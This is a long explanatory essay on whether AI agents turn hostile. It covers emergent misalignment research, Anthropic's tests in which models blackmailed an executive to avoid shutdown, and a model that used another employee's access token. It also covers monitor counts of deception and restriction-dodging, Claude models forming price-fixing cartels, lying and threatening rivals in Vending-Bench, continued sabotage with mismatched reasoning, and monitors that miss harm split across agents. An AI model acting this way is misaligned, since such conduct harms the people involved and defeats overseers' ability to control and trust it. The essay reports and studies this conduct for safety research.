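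In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside the models. They compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks activity into patterns called features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. Marks and colleagues point out that it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. When OpenAI produced the effect in its reasoning model o3-mini, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

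If fine-tuning merely brings out villains that the model already knows, we need to find out which texts they came from and whether those texts alone would bring them out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated both questions in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, with 5,400 examples in each field. Afterwards, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% for models fine-tuned on good advice in the same fields. Steering a model with a single feature could also produce this kind of behaviour without fine-tuning on bad advice, in up to 62% of one model's answers.

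The team then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This is the best evidence that a model's villain characters come from text about conflict. But fine-tuning models on those human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned. It did when the team first had a language model turn the same content into questions and answers.

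Vetter and colleagues conclude that the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing must matter. If the form matters, a natural explanation is that a document about a tyrant describes somebody else, whereas a tyrannical answer to a user's question comes from the assistant itself. If the phrasing matters, the result casts some doubt on studies that add synthetic stories, because a model may respond to them differently than to the human writing they imitate.

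The spread to general malice is real but uneven. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduced it with insecure code in models from four families, including GPT-4.1 and a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that it affects answers to some questions much more than others, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions.

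Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues, who argue that training on narrow data alone doesn't realistically represent how companies train models, and that experimenters should mix in ordinary data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time.

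*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks, under realistic conditions, also became misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training then made the models behave in chat, but they remained misaligned when they worked as agents. Cheating stopped leading to broader misalignment when the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. The text a model is trained on can therefore affect whether its later misconduct spreads.

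The fine-tuning data in these experiments consists of bad code, bad advice and cheating, and contains almost no conflict. It can still make a model malicious, so a model can develop a hostile disposition without being fine-tuned on conflict. However, most of the tests question one model at a time, and none shows whether a model that talks about destroying the world would disable another agent's account.

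### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) offers an explanation. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, so it didn't cover tests that put the model in charge of a company's email. In such a test, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in that story would. The researchers think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

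The explanation spread quickly. Euronews (2026) compared Claude to a reader who identifies a little too strongly with a character. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quoted the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

To reduce blackmail, Anthropic researchers had a model write stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution. They trained base models on these stories, then gave them a small amount of general chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations with users. Some showed the AI setting boundaries or handling self-criticism, because the researchers thought a model whose idea of character comes from humans would benefit from examples of good mental health. The most effective mixture combined stories with documents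 about the constitution and reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

However, the remedy's success doesn't show what caused the blackmail. Stories about a kind AI could reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from crime novels or worked it out from the situation. To show that science fiction was responsible, the company would have to remove science fiction from the pretraining text and see whether the blackmail stopped, and the post reports no such experiment. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't know what makes the stories work.

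One of their results bears on the cause. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it did so considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model associates worse behaviour with AIs in general than with the character Anthropic trained. The result doesn't show where that association came from, and the model still sabotaged the research quite often under the name Claude.

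The blogger seawasp objects that Anthropic blames the wrong stories. Far more of the training text is about people than about AI, and people threaten and blackmail to protect themselves. Writers also favor conflict, because a book without it would not sell. On this view, a model learns self-protection from text about people and would apply it to itself even if nobody had ever imagined an evil computer.

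The filtering experiment by Tice and his colleagues partly tests this. It left the stories about humans in place, and misaligned choices still fell by almost half on the textbook questions, so text about AI seems to have an effect of its own. But the model trained on the filtered data still made the misaligned choice 22% of the time. Some of those choices could come from text about humans, and some could be guesses by a small model.

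The blackmail test is also open to the objection that the experimenter wrote the story. Understanding AI points out that the company's whole email system contained eleven messages, which revealed both the planned shutdown and an affair by the executive responsible for it. This fits Anthropic's own description of the model continuing a dramatic story. It also limits what we can conclude from the test about agents that do routine work, because their logs look less like the start of such a story.

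Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the version for a general audience, traces the behaviour both to the pretrained model and to post-training that didn't discourage it enough. Headlines about science fiction also omit this second cause. Stories about evil computers had been in the training text all along, and the safety training had been sufficient while people used the models mainly for chat. The failures came when the models acted as agents in situations that the training didn't cover.

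### Is internet text a state of nature?

David Mark argues that the open internet, as training text, is a Hobbesian state of nature in which truth and falsehood compete only by how often they appear, with no sovereign to decide between them. Post-training then acts as a kind of government, which in his view restrains what the model expresses without changing what it is. He calls the result "compliance without character" and argues that it gives way under pressure. Mark would rather train models from the start in structured environments that reward cooperation, and expose them to adversaries only gradually.

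The comparison with Hobbes is loose. He described a war between parties who can hurt each other and have nobody to stop them. The training data is only a record, and most of the people who wrote it lived under governments, worked for employers or posted on moderated sites. Frequency alone also doesn't determine what a model learns. Because prediction depends on context, a model can learn that a conspiracy theory is likely on one kind of website and unlikely in a textbook, however often the theory appears overall.

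But the idea that post-training only covers up what a model learned earlier doesn't depend on the comparison, and the experiments give it some support. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* still differed after identical post-training. Tice and his colleagues also cite work by Ji and colleagues, who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. And MacDiarmid's models behaved well in chat but not when they worked as agents, so they seem to have learned to comply in chat without acquiring the character to behave well elsewhere.

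Several findings count against the idea that pretraining leaves a model hostile and post-training only hides it. If that were true, anything that weakened the post-training should expose the same hostility. But training on insecure code made models malicious when the code was unexplained, and left them normal when a user had asked for it as teaching material. The code did much the same thing in both cases, but it implied a different kind of character behind it. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in models that had no safety training. Since nothing was hiding hostility in those models, it should have been visible before the fine-tuning. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a misaligned model, which would be surprising if hostility were its natural state.

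Li's results are also a problem for Mark's view, since a model trained on more abusive text was, within limits, easier to make polite. A model before post-training is better described as having many possible characters, good and bad, than as being at war underneath. Mark's point about pressure is stronger. A developer can make the helpful character dominant in the situations it trains for but still leave the choice of character to chance in situations it didn't anticipate, which until recently included most work with tools.

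## Why finished assistants rarely threaten anyone

If post-training leaves a model's character to chance in unfamiliar situations, it matters how often a finished model turns hostile. No developer appears to have published a count of the threats its models make in ordinary customer use. The available figures come from tests and from companies' monitoring of their own use of the models, and they cover misconduct in general, not just threats.

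The most detailed evidence is for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to selected partners in June 2026. (Fable 5, the public version, is the same model with extra safeguards.) Anthropic ran an automated monitor over most of the model's traffic inside the company, including real work and tests.

| What the monitor found | How often |
|---|---|
| Getting round a restriction to complete the user's task | Under 0.01% of outputs |
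| Reading more permission into an instruction than it gave | Under 0.01% of outputs |
| Inventing security-relevant facts, such as a user's approval | Under 0.01% of outputs |
| Workaround scripts that delete themselves | Under 0.001% of outputs |
| Agents killing each other's processes | One incident |
| Overtly malicious actions | None |

A serious threat would presumably count as overtly malicious, so such threats were probably very rare in this traffic. The monitor may have missed some, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

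A rate per output also makes misconduct look rarer than a rate per task. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.01% of its outputs and produces 500 outputs on a long job. The chance that it misbehaves at least once is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%, if the lapses are independent, and lower if they cluster. Rates per session are higher, too. For example, Anthropic flags 1–2% of coding sessions for destructive actions, such as deleting files or altering a live database without adequate permission.

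Developers also run behavioural audits, in which one AI model plays the user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another, and a third model scores the result. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran about 2,900 of these investigations, based on about 1,450 scenarios. The scores for harmful actions the model took on its own initiative were very low. But they aren't rates, because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every kind of misconduct. A chat about personal finance, for example, counts towards the average for political propaganda. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. None of the published measures deals specifically with threats or with hostility to other agents.

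The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, ran a smaller public audit of Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026. Anthropic reports that a light review found only one clear case of seriously concerning high-stakes behaviour, in which Opus 4.8 was following another AI system's instructions to join in. A model can therefore join in such behaviour even if it doesn't start it.

Models can often recognise a test and may behave better when they do, which weakens all test results. When the institute asked Mythos 5 to tell real records of use from synthetic copies, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 72% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic tried suppressing the internal activity associated with suspecting a test and saw no dramatic change in behaviour, which is some reassurance about the situations its tests cover.

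### How post-training makes threats rare

Developers usually begin post-training by collecting conversations in which an assistant answers well. They train the model to predict the assistant's replies, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. After training on thousands of calm replies to rude users, the model becomes likely to answer an insult calmly.

Preference feedback then works on replies that the model writes itself. People compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. (Anthropic uses workers on data platforms for this, and also for trying to provoke bad replies.) From these choices the developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to give each reply a score, *r*. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

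P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of three points means that people choose A about 95% of the time. The assistant then generates many replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Because human comparisons are slow and expensive, developers also write down principles and have a model judge replies against them. Anthropic says Claude's constitution plays a crucial role in training. For agents, developers add rewards for finishing tasks. The model scores well if its program passes the tests or its simulated business makes money, and the methods it used may have little effect on the score.

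The effect of training on scores can be written as a formula. Developers commonly reward a high score but penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The ideal result of that trade-off is

P_after(reply) ∝ P_before(reply) × e^(r(reply) / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model initially answers an insult with a threat once in 1,000 times, and threats score 9β lower than other replies. Training divides the odds of a threat by e^9, which is about 8,100, so threats fall to about one in eight million. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula.

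The probability of a threat never reaches zero. More importantly, the formula favours high-scoring behaviour, whether peaceful or hostile. If threatening a supplier scored 5β *higher* than the alternatives in a business simulation, the same procedure would raise the probability of a threat from 0.1% to about 13%.

### Why chat training may not carry over to agents

In a chat, a threat rarely earns a high reward. The assistant has no rival and nothing to gain by frightening the user, so the rewards for politeness and helpfulness favor the same behavior. For an agent, those rewards can conflict, for example when it has to change a file to finish the job but its instructions say to leave the file alone.

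In one of Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access token, reasoned that using the token was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. The model seems to have learned the relevant norm, but its tendency to finish the task was stronger.

Training on tasks can encourage persistence. Anthropic had other models review several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos 5. They found that it recovered answers from leaked files, retried failed actions many times and used narrow arguments to justify getting round explicit constraints. They found no clear sign of unexpected goals. These habits are mostly forms of persistence, and none requires ill will. They could still lead to trouble with another agent if that agent is preventing the model from finishing a task.

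Some of what a model learns in chat probably carries over to its work as an agent. Mythos 5 never sabotaged safety research unprompted when the UK AI Security Institute ran it as a research agent in a simulated AI company. But that learning may not carry over to situations that chat training never covered, and Kutasov and colleagues looked to the lack of training on such situations for the cause of Claude's blackmail.

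### Blackmail to avoid replacement

The blackmail experiments are the best-known exception to the good behaviour of finished assistants. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email and the goal of advancing American competitiveness. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair, and that he would shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it with a system that had a different goal. The model could accept the shutdown, but it could also send email without approval, so it could appeal to a colleague or threaten to expose the affair.

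Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. All five were finished assistants, and nobody had told them to threaten anyone.

The researchers then varied the two sources of pressure, the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. Either could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. With neither present, the models did not misbehave, even though the affair was still there to exploit, so access to damaging information wasn't sufficient.

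Critics called the scenario contrived because the handful of emails in the company's system supplied both the motive and the means for blackmail. The researchers conceded much of this. They had put the important facts side by side and made the alternatives look unpromising, and they knew of no such case in real use. In a later experiment, Hopman and colleagues prevented most of the blackmail by removing one instruction, which also shows how much the behavior depended on the prompt.

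One result counts against the view that the models were only playing along with a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it had knowingly been acting out a fiction, you might expect more blackmail in the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. However, a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acts, and a model playing a role could also write that the story is real as part of that role.

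Anthropic's own description of Claude Opus 4 at its release was much milder. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the company as calling extreme actions such as blackmail "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones. These actions occurred when ethical means were unavailable and the prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. Within weeks, Anthropic had published a scenario in which the same model blackmailed someone almost every time. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a behaviour can be rare across a wide range of situations and nearly certain in one of them. An average over the whole range hides that one situation.

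Newer models show less unprompted self-preservation, the closest measure in the audits. Mythos 5 and the other Claude models Anthropic compared it with all scored very low. The emphasis of research has also shifted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up the blackmail study with four other agentic failures: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling. These are serious, but none is a threat made to avoid replacement.

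### Cartels and price wars

The executive in the blackmail test was human, so Vending-Bench Arena is a better guide to how assistants treat each other. In the Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. The Arena comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on running businesses. In the related solo test, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can.

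Claude Opus 4.6 was very good at this. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how the model made more money than its rivals, partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 told one supplier it was a loyal, exclusive customer, although it had been ordering from others, and got a 40% discount. In the Arena, it organised a price-fixing cartel with all three of its competitors. Andon Labs found similar conduct in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including one agent using its control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

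Anthropic confirms that training Opus 4.7 on business skills and against adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". The company trained Opus 4.8 without this material and reports that it didn't show the same misaligned behaviour in Vending-Bench.

Some of this behaviour persisted, although Anderson's account of the episode suggests that it disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no lying about refunds and no use of supplies as leverage. But the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and frequently threatened price wars against agents that undercut the agreed price. In one message, it warned a competitor that it and its partner had deeper reserves and that the competitor "would bleed out first", then added that it didn't want that for any of them.

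The model threatened to lower its prices to make another agent keep to an illegal agreement, even though it no longer had the training that Anthropic blamed. This is mild compared with blackmail, and many human shopkeepers have made the same threat. Anthropic was explaining dishonesty, and claimed only that the training contributed, so it may be right about the lies without explaining much about the threats.

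Removing the training also hurt the agent's business results. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 finished the year in the solo test with $2,992 on average, against $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership" upgrade, and accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 negotiated. A company that lets an agent buy and sell wants it to resist fraud, but the training that helped with this apparently also made the agent more willing to swindle others.

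The two models may differ in many ways besides the business training, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment. Opus 4.8 was also often incompetent. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It may have formed fewer cartels because it was worse at business in general. To isolate the effect of the business training, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without it and count lies, cartels and threats per message in each version.

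Later models don't show steady improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. It sent other agents about six times as many messages as Opus 4.8 did, but its rate of collusion was still more than double Opus 4.8's after the testers adjusted for this. It also planned to control a competitor's prices by making the competitor a dependent wholesale customer. It wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization".

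Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, made even more money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it reached a record average balance of $11,182, and that it invented supplier bids and coordinated prices. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with competitors, while a GPT model broke two and a Kimi model broke one. Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. In May, Anthropic said it was working on new training to improve business ability while keeping behaviour ethical. It isn't public whether Opus 5 received such training or, if it did, what effect the training had.

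The Arena is weak evidence by the standard for Hobbesian dynamics, because its prompt tells the agents to compete. The version given to Fable 5, which Anthropic reproduces, tells the agent to outperform the others and warns that only the most profitable agents will continue after a year and the rest will be shut down. However, the prompt doesn't order agents to lie or fix prices, and models given the same task have behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused to collude, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gain.

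When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its reasons were usually different. The simulation has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and the model wondered whether collusion would get it reported. It once skipped a price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs interprets this as fear of consequences rather than ethics. Even a weak version of what Hobbes called a common power deterred some of the collusion, but such restraint lasts only as long as the agent expects someone to enforce the rules. In other runs, the same model decided that the tool didn't cover price coordination and went ahead.

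Post-training helps to explain both the politeness of assistants and some of their hostility, and neither depends much on the history of war in the training text. A developer that rewards an agent for profit in a market full of cheats encourages hard bargaining. Unless the developer also penalises lies and threats in that setting, some of them are likely to be rewarded too.

### Is everyday friendliness good evidence?

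*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* argues that friendly behaviour in ordinary conditions tells us very little. Some models might care about being helpful, while others might have stranger drives that coincide with helpfulness most of the time. Both kinds would be pleasant to talk to, because developers train all assistants to be pleasant. It compares this to evolution, which selected early humans for passing on their genes. They were good at it, but once humans had the technology, they invented contraception and birth rates collapsed. On this view, you have to watch a mind under strange and intense pressure to find out what it really pursues.

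If two hypotheses predict equally friendly conversation, even a million friendly conversations don't change the odds between them. For example, Opus 5 had excellent audit scores but broke more truces in the Arena than the GPT and Kimi models did.

But the argument proves less about hostility than it may seem to. The page supports it with a long list of bad behaviour, including cheating at programming, flattery, antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. These cases show that training for niceness often fails, but most are not hostile acts and hardly any involve another agent. The most alarming cases come from constructed tests or from an early version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic didn't release. The page also acknowledges that so many of the examples involve Claude because Anthropic looks for them more than other companies do.

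On the persona account, an extreme scenario changes which character the model is likely to play, so a test can produce the hostile character it was meant to detect. Similarly, a man who would steal bread in a famine isn't secretly a thief in ordinary times, and his neighbours are right to trust him then. If most agents spend most of their time on routine work, their record in that work best predicts most of what they will do.

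Models can also show restraint under pressure. In the same contest where Fable 5 fixed prices, it refused to commit insurance fraud even when pressed, although it suspected its world was a simulation. A model that was only superficially well behaved might be expected to do both.

In any busy software project, two agents could be given conflicting instructions or keep undoing each other's work. Friendly conversations with individual users are poor evidence of how agents would behave in those cases. So are blackmail tests, which depend on rare situations, such as an executive with an affair and a five o'clock deadline. The useful tests apply pressures that agents will meet at work, without building a story around them.

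An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that being already partway through something is one such pressure. The institute gave models a record in which they appeared to have begun sabotaging safety research, then watched what they did next. Mythos 5, which never began such sabotage unprompted, actively continued it 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In 69% of the cases where Mythos 5 continued and the record included reasoning, its reasoning didn't match what it showed openly. The institute cautions that a model may never meet such a record in real use, but also suggests that small misdeeds could escalate into larger ones in the same way. An agent in a long dispute has this kind of record, because its log contains its own earlier attacks, so a model that almost never starts a fight might still continue one that began by accident.

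## Which deployment conditions keep the peace

An assistant in an ordinary chat has little opportunity to fight anyone. It deals with one user, it can only write text, and the user can close the window at any time. The same model running as an agent on a shared server may have a command line, hours to use it, and several other agents nearby. Its good behaviour in chat could be partly due to the conditions there. If so, moving it to the server could bring back some of Hobbes's causes of quarrel without changing its disposition.

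| Condition | Ordinary chat | Shared agent environment | Effect on Hobbes's causes | Tested or argued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | None | Other agents, some with conflicting tasks | Rivals restore competition | Partly tested |
| Scarce resources | The provider allocates computing power | Agents share files, money or machine time | Scarcity restores competition | Tested, with mixed results |
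| Persistence and memory | Many conversations start afresh | Agents work for hours and keep a log | Memory can feed diffidence or support promises | Mostly argued |
| Power to harm | Words only | Commands that stop other agents | Power restores diffidence | Argued |
| Knowledge of the others | The assistant can ask the user | An agent may see only that its work has gone | Ignorance restores diffidence | Mostly argued |
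| Ability to talk | Talking is all the assistant does | Depends on the operator | Talk can remove diffidence, but can also help collusion | Tested, with mixed results |
| Reputation | Little at stake | Agents often start with none | Its absence weakens glory, but also removes a deterrent | Argued |
| Common power that can act in time | The user can stop the assistant | The operator may be away or too slow | Enforcement removes diffidence and limits competition | Partly tested |

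The best evidence about rivals comes from the blackmail study, in which models with no conflict of goals and no planned replacement did not misbehave, although the potential victim was human. The evidence that scarcity causes hostility is weaker. Most models never attacked in the simulated world where agents ran out of energy. Anthropic's agents flooded the job queue when they had no other way to coordinate, so the lack of a queueing rule may have caused as much of the harm as the shortage did.

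Memory could make hostility either more or less likely. An agent with a long log can hold a grudge or keep a promise, while an assistant that starts each conversation afresh can do neither. The test in which Mythos 5 continued sabotage suggests that a record of past attacks may also be a risk, though that test included no rival agent.

Agents' power to harm each other matters because Hobbes's argument about equality applies to them. If every agent has administrator rights, the first to lock the others out may win outright, so waiting is dangerous. Anthropic reports no runs in which agents had conflicting tasks but no means of locking each other out. Such agents would do less damage, but we can only guess whether they would also be less suspicious of each other.

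Talking helps agents only if they say what matters and can tell whom to believe, and Anthropic tested both abilities. In one experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

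In the other experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This matters for disputes between agents because knowing what each agent's user asked for would clear up a misunderstanding, but usually only that agent knows it.

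Talking can also help agents collude, as it did in Anthropic's pricing game. But when Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Forbidding messages may therefore fail to prevent collusion, while removing a way for agents to settle misunderstandings.

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether reputation reduces hostility between AI agents. According to Anthropic, reputation penalizes manipulation among people. An agent that nobody remembers has no reputation to protect, so it has little to lose by cheating.

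A common power, such as an arbiter over the agents, works best against diffidence, Hobbes's term for distrust of others. Pomona College points out that Hobbes's argument needs causes of conflict that a state can solve. A state can greatly reduce people's fear of their neighbours, but it couldn't change them if they were inherently evil. By the same reasoning, an arbiter should reduce conflict more among agents that fear each other than among agents with a hostile disposition, which it could only restrain. The arbiter also has to be quick, because agents that send 30 requests a second can do a great deal before a person who checks the logs every hour notices anything. In Vending-Bench Arena, a reporting tool deterred Opus 4.8 from some of its collusion, which is some evidence that even weak enforcement matters.

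### When lost work looks like sabotage

Suppose two agents share a server, and each can either hold back or strike, which disables the other. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one strikes, it gets 2 and its victim gets 0. If both strike, each gets 1. Both do best when both hold back, so an agent has reason to strike only if it expects the other to strike.

If *s* is the chance that the other agent strikes, holding back is worth 3(1 − *s*) on average, and striking is worth 2(1 − *s*) + *s*, or 2 − *s*. Holding back is better when *s* is below 1/2. This is safer than the earlier example with the neighbour, where a 10% chance of attack was enough to justify striking first.

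Now one of the agents finds its work undone. Before this happened, it thought there was a 5% chance that the other agent was a saboteur, and that a saboteur would undo its work with probability 0.9. If *u* is the probability that the work would be undone without a saboteur, Bayes' rule gives

P(saboteur | work undone) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × *u*).

If the agent thinks innocent causes rarely undo work and sets *u* at 0.02, the chance of a saboteur rises to about 70%. Assuming that saboteurs always strike and innocent peers never do, striking is worth 1.3 and holding back only 0.9. But a peer may have a conflicting task, such as restoring the files the agent keeps changing. If the agent takes this into account and sets *u* at 0.5, the chance of a saboteur is only about 9%. Holding back is then worth 2.7, against 1.9 for striking. The evidence is the same in both cases, and the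 only difference is whether the agent thought of an innocent explanation.

A single loss justifies a strike only if ordinary events on a server undo an agent's work less than about one time in twenty (*u* below about 0.05). Repeated losses are harder to interpret. With *u* at 0.5, each loss multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, so an agent that treated every loss as independent evidence would put the probability of a saboteur above 50% at the sixth. That would be a mistake if a peer with a conflicting task was causing all the losses, because it would keep undoing the work for as long as it kept its task, and the later losses would add little evidence of sabotage.

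The example assumes that there are only two agents, that they choose once and at the same time, and that the payoffs are the same for both. Lost work doesn't count as a strike, because the agent can still respond. The probabilities are invented, and a language model may not weigh its options in anything like this way. Anthropic's experiment with three target languages at least fits the general idea, since some of the fights ended after the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions.

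However, considering innocent explanations isn't always enough. Suppose innocent peers also strike out of fear, with probability *f*. With a 9% chance of a saboteur, the total chance of being struck is about 0.09 + 0.91*f*. If *f* is above about 0.45, this total exceeds 1/2 and striking is again the better choice. Eliminating saboteurs would raise that threshold only to 0.50. At the 0.45 threshold, most of the danger comes from frightened agents, and each one's fear depends on how frightened it thinks the other is.

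The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study this problem in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, which models two players who decide at the same time whether to buy weapons. Almost every player would prefer that neither did, but there is a small chance that a player always wants to arm. Players also differ in how readily they arm, and neither can see how readily the other would. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is an arms race with certainty. The few who always arm give the most nervous players a reason to arm, which gives the slightly less nervous a reason, and so on through the whole population. Players can usually avoid the race if they can talk first and those who always arm are rare enough. In later work, Baliga and Sjöström use "Hobbesian trap" for an attack made out of fear that the other side will strike first, and say it can occur when nothing assures the parties of lasting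 peace.

*Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015) argues that Hobbes himself saw uncertainty as the primary cause of conflict, ahead of people's selfishness.

### Copies of the same model

Many shared environments contain copies of the same model. An agent that knows this could reason that its copy, facing the same choice with the same information, will make the same decision. Then either both hold back and get 3, or both strike and get 1, so the agent should hold back. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. It also fails if the copies have different tasks and logs, as agents in a dispute usually do.

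The experiments don't show that similarity reliably brings peace. In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents agreed very easily. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Anthropic reports no comparison with mixed groups of models in either game, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement or the defection came from similarity.

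Copies also have trouble when they need to do different things. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each make something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. This behavior isn't hostile, but agents that pick the same name or file are more likely to damage each other's work and then wonder which agent did it.

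Suppose each of three agents has a 10% chance of mistaking an accident for sabotage. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one makes the mistake, but only a 0.1% chance that all three do. If they are perfect copies in the same situation, their mistakes are correlated and both chances are 10%. Copies are therefore less likely to have a false alarm, but when they do, none of them is calm enough to suggest another explanation. The second effect matters more if one calm agent could have stopped the fight.

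Discussion within a group may not correct a shared mistake either. *MAEBE* (2025) compared the moral judgements of single models with those of groups, including groups made up of copies of the same model. The groups' answers often shifted towards the ends of the rating scale, apparently because the models responded to each other's answers by taking stronger positions. If suspicion works the same way, three mildly suspicious copies could become very suspicious by talking to each other.

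Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate correlated failures. He says many agents can go wrong together when bad ideas spread from agent to agent, or when something in a shared environment, such as a widely used code repository, affects all of them at once. He cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of bad ideas is currently easy to prevent, but he says a related kind of spread, through subliminal associations, would be much harder to filter or monitor. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

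### Safe agents in unsafe groups

Developers mostly test one agent at a time, but several proofs show that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) has the simplest idea. If a forbidden result requires two abilities, two agents with one ability each are harmless alone and dangerous together. For example, if one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company, they can leak the records together, though neither could do so alone.

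*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses an example with two kinds of agents. A sender only sends its code number. A receiver runs a dangerous program if it gets one particular number, and otherwise stops. Every agent is safe alone, and a pair is unsafe only if the sender's number is the one that triggers the receiver.

They then show that no list of approved agents can allow every safe pair and block every unsafe one. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are a safe pair, so such a list would have to include both. It would also have to include sender 2 and receiver 1, which are safe together too. But then it would allow sender 1 and receiver 1, which are unsafe together. A stricter list could keep the dangerous program from running, for example by rejecting every receiver, but it would also reject many harmless pairs. Even agents that would never run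 the program could each run a harmless-looking half of it and combine the results, and a monitor watching only one agent would detect nothing wrong.

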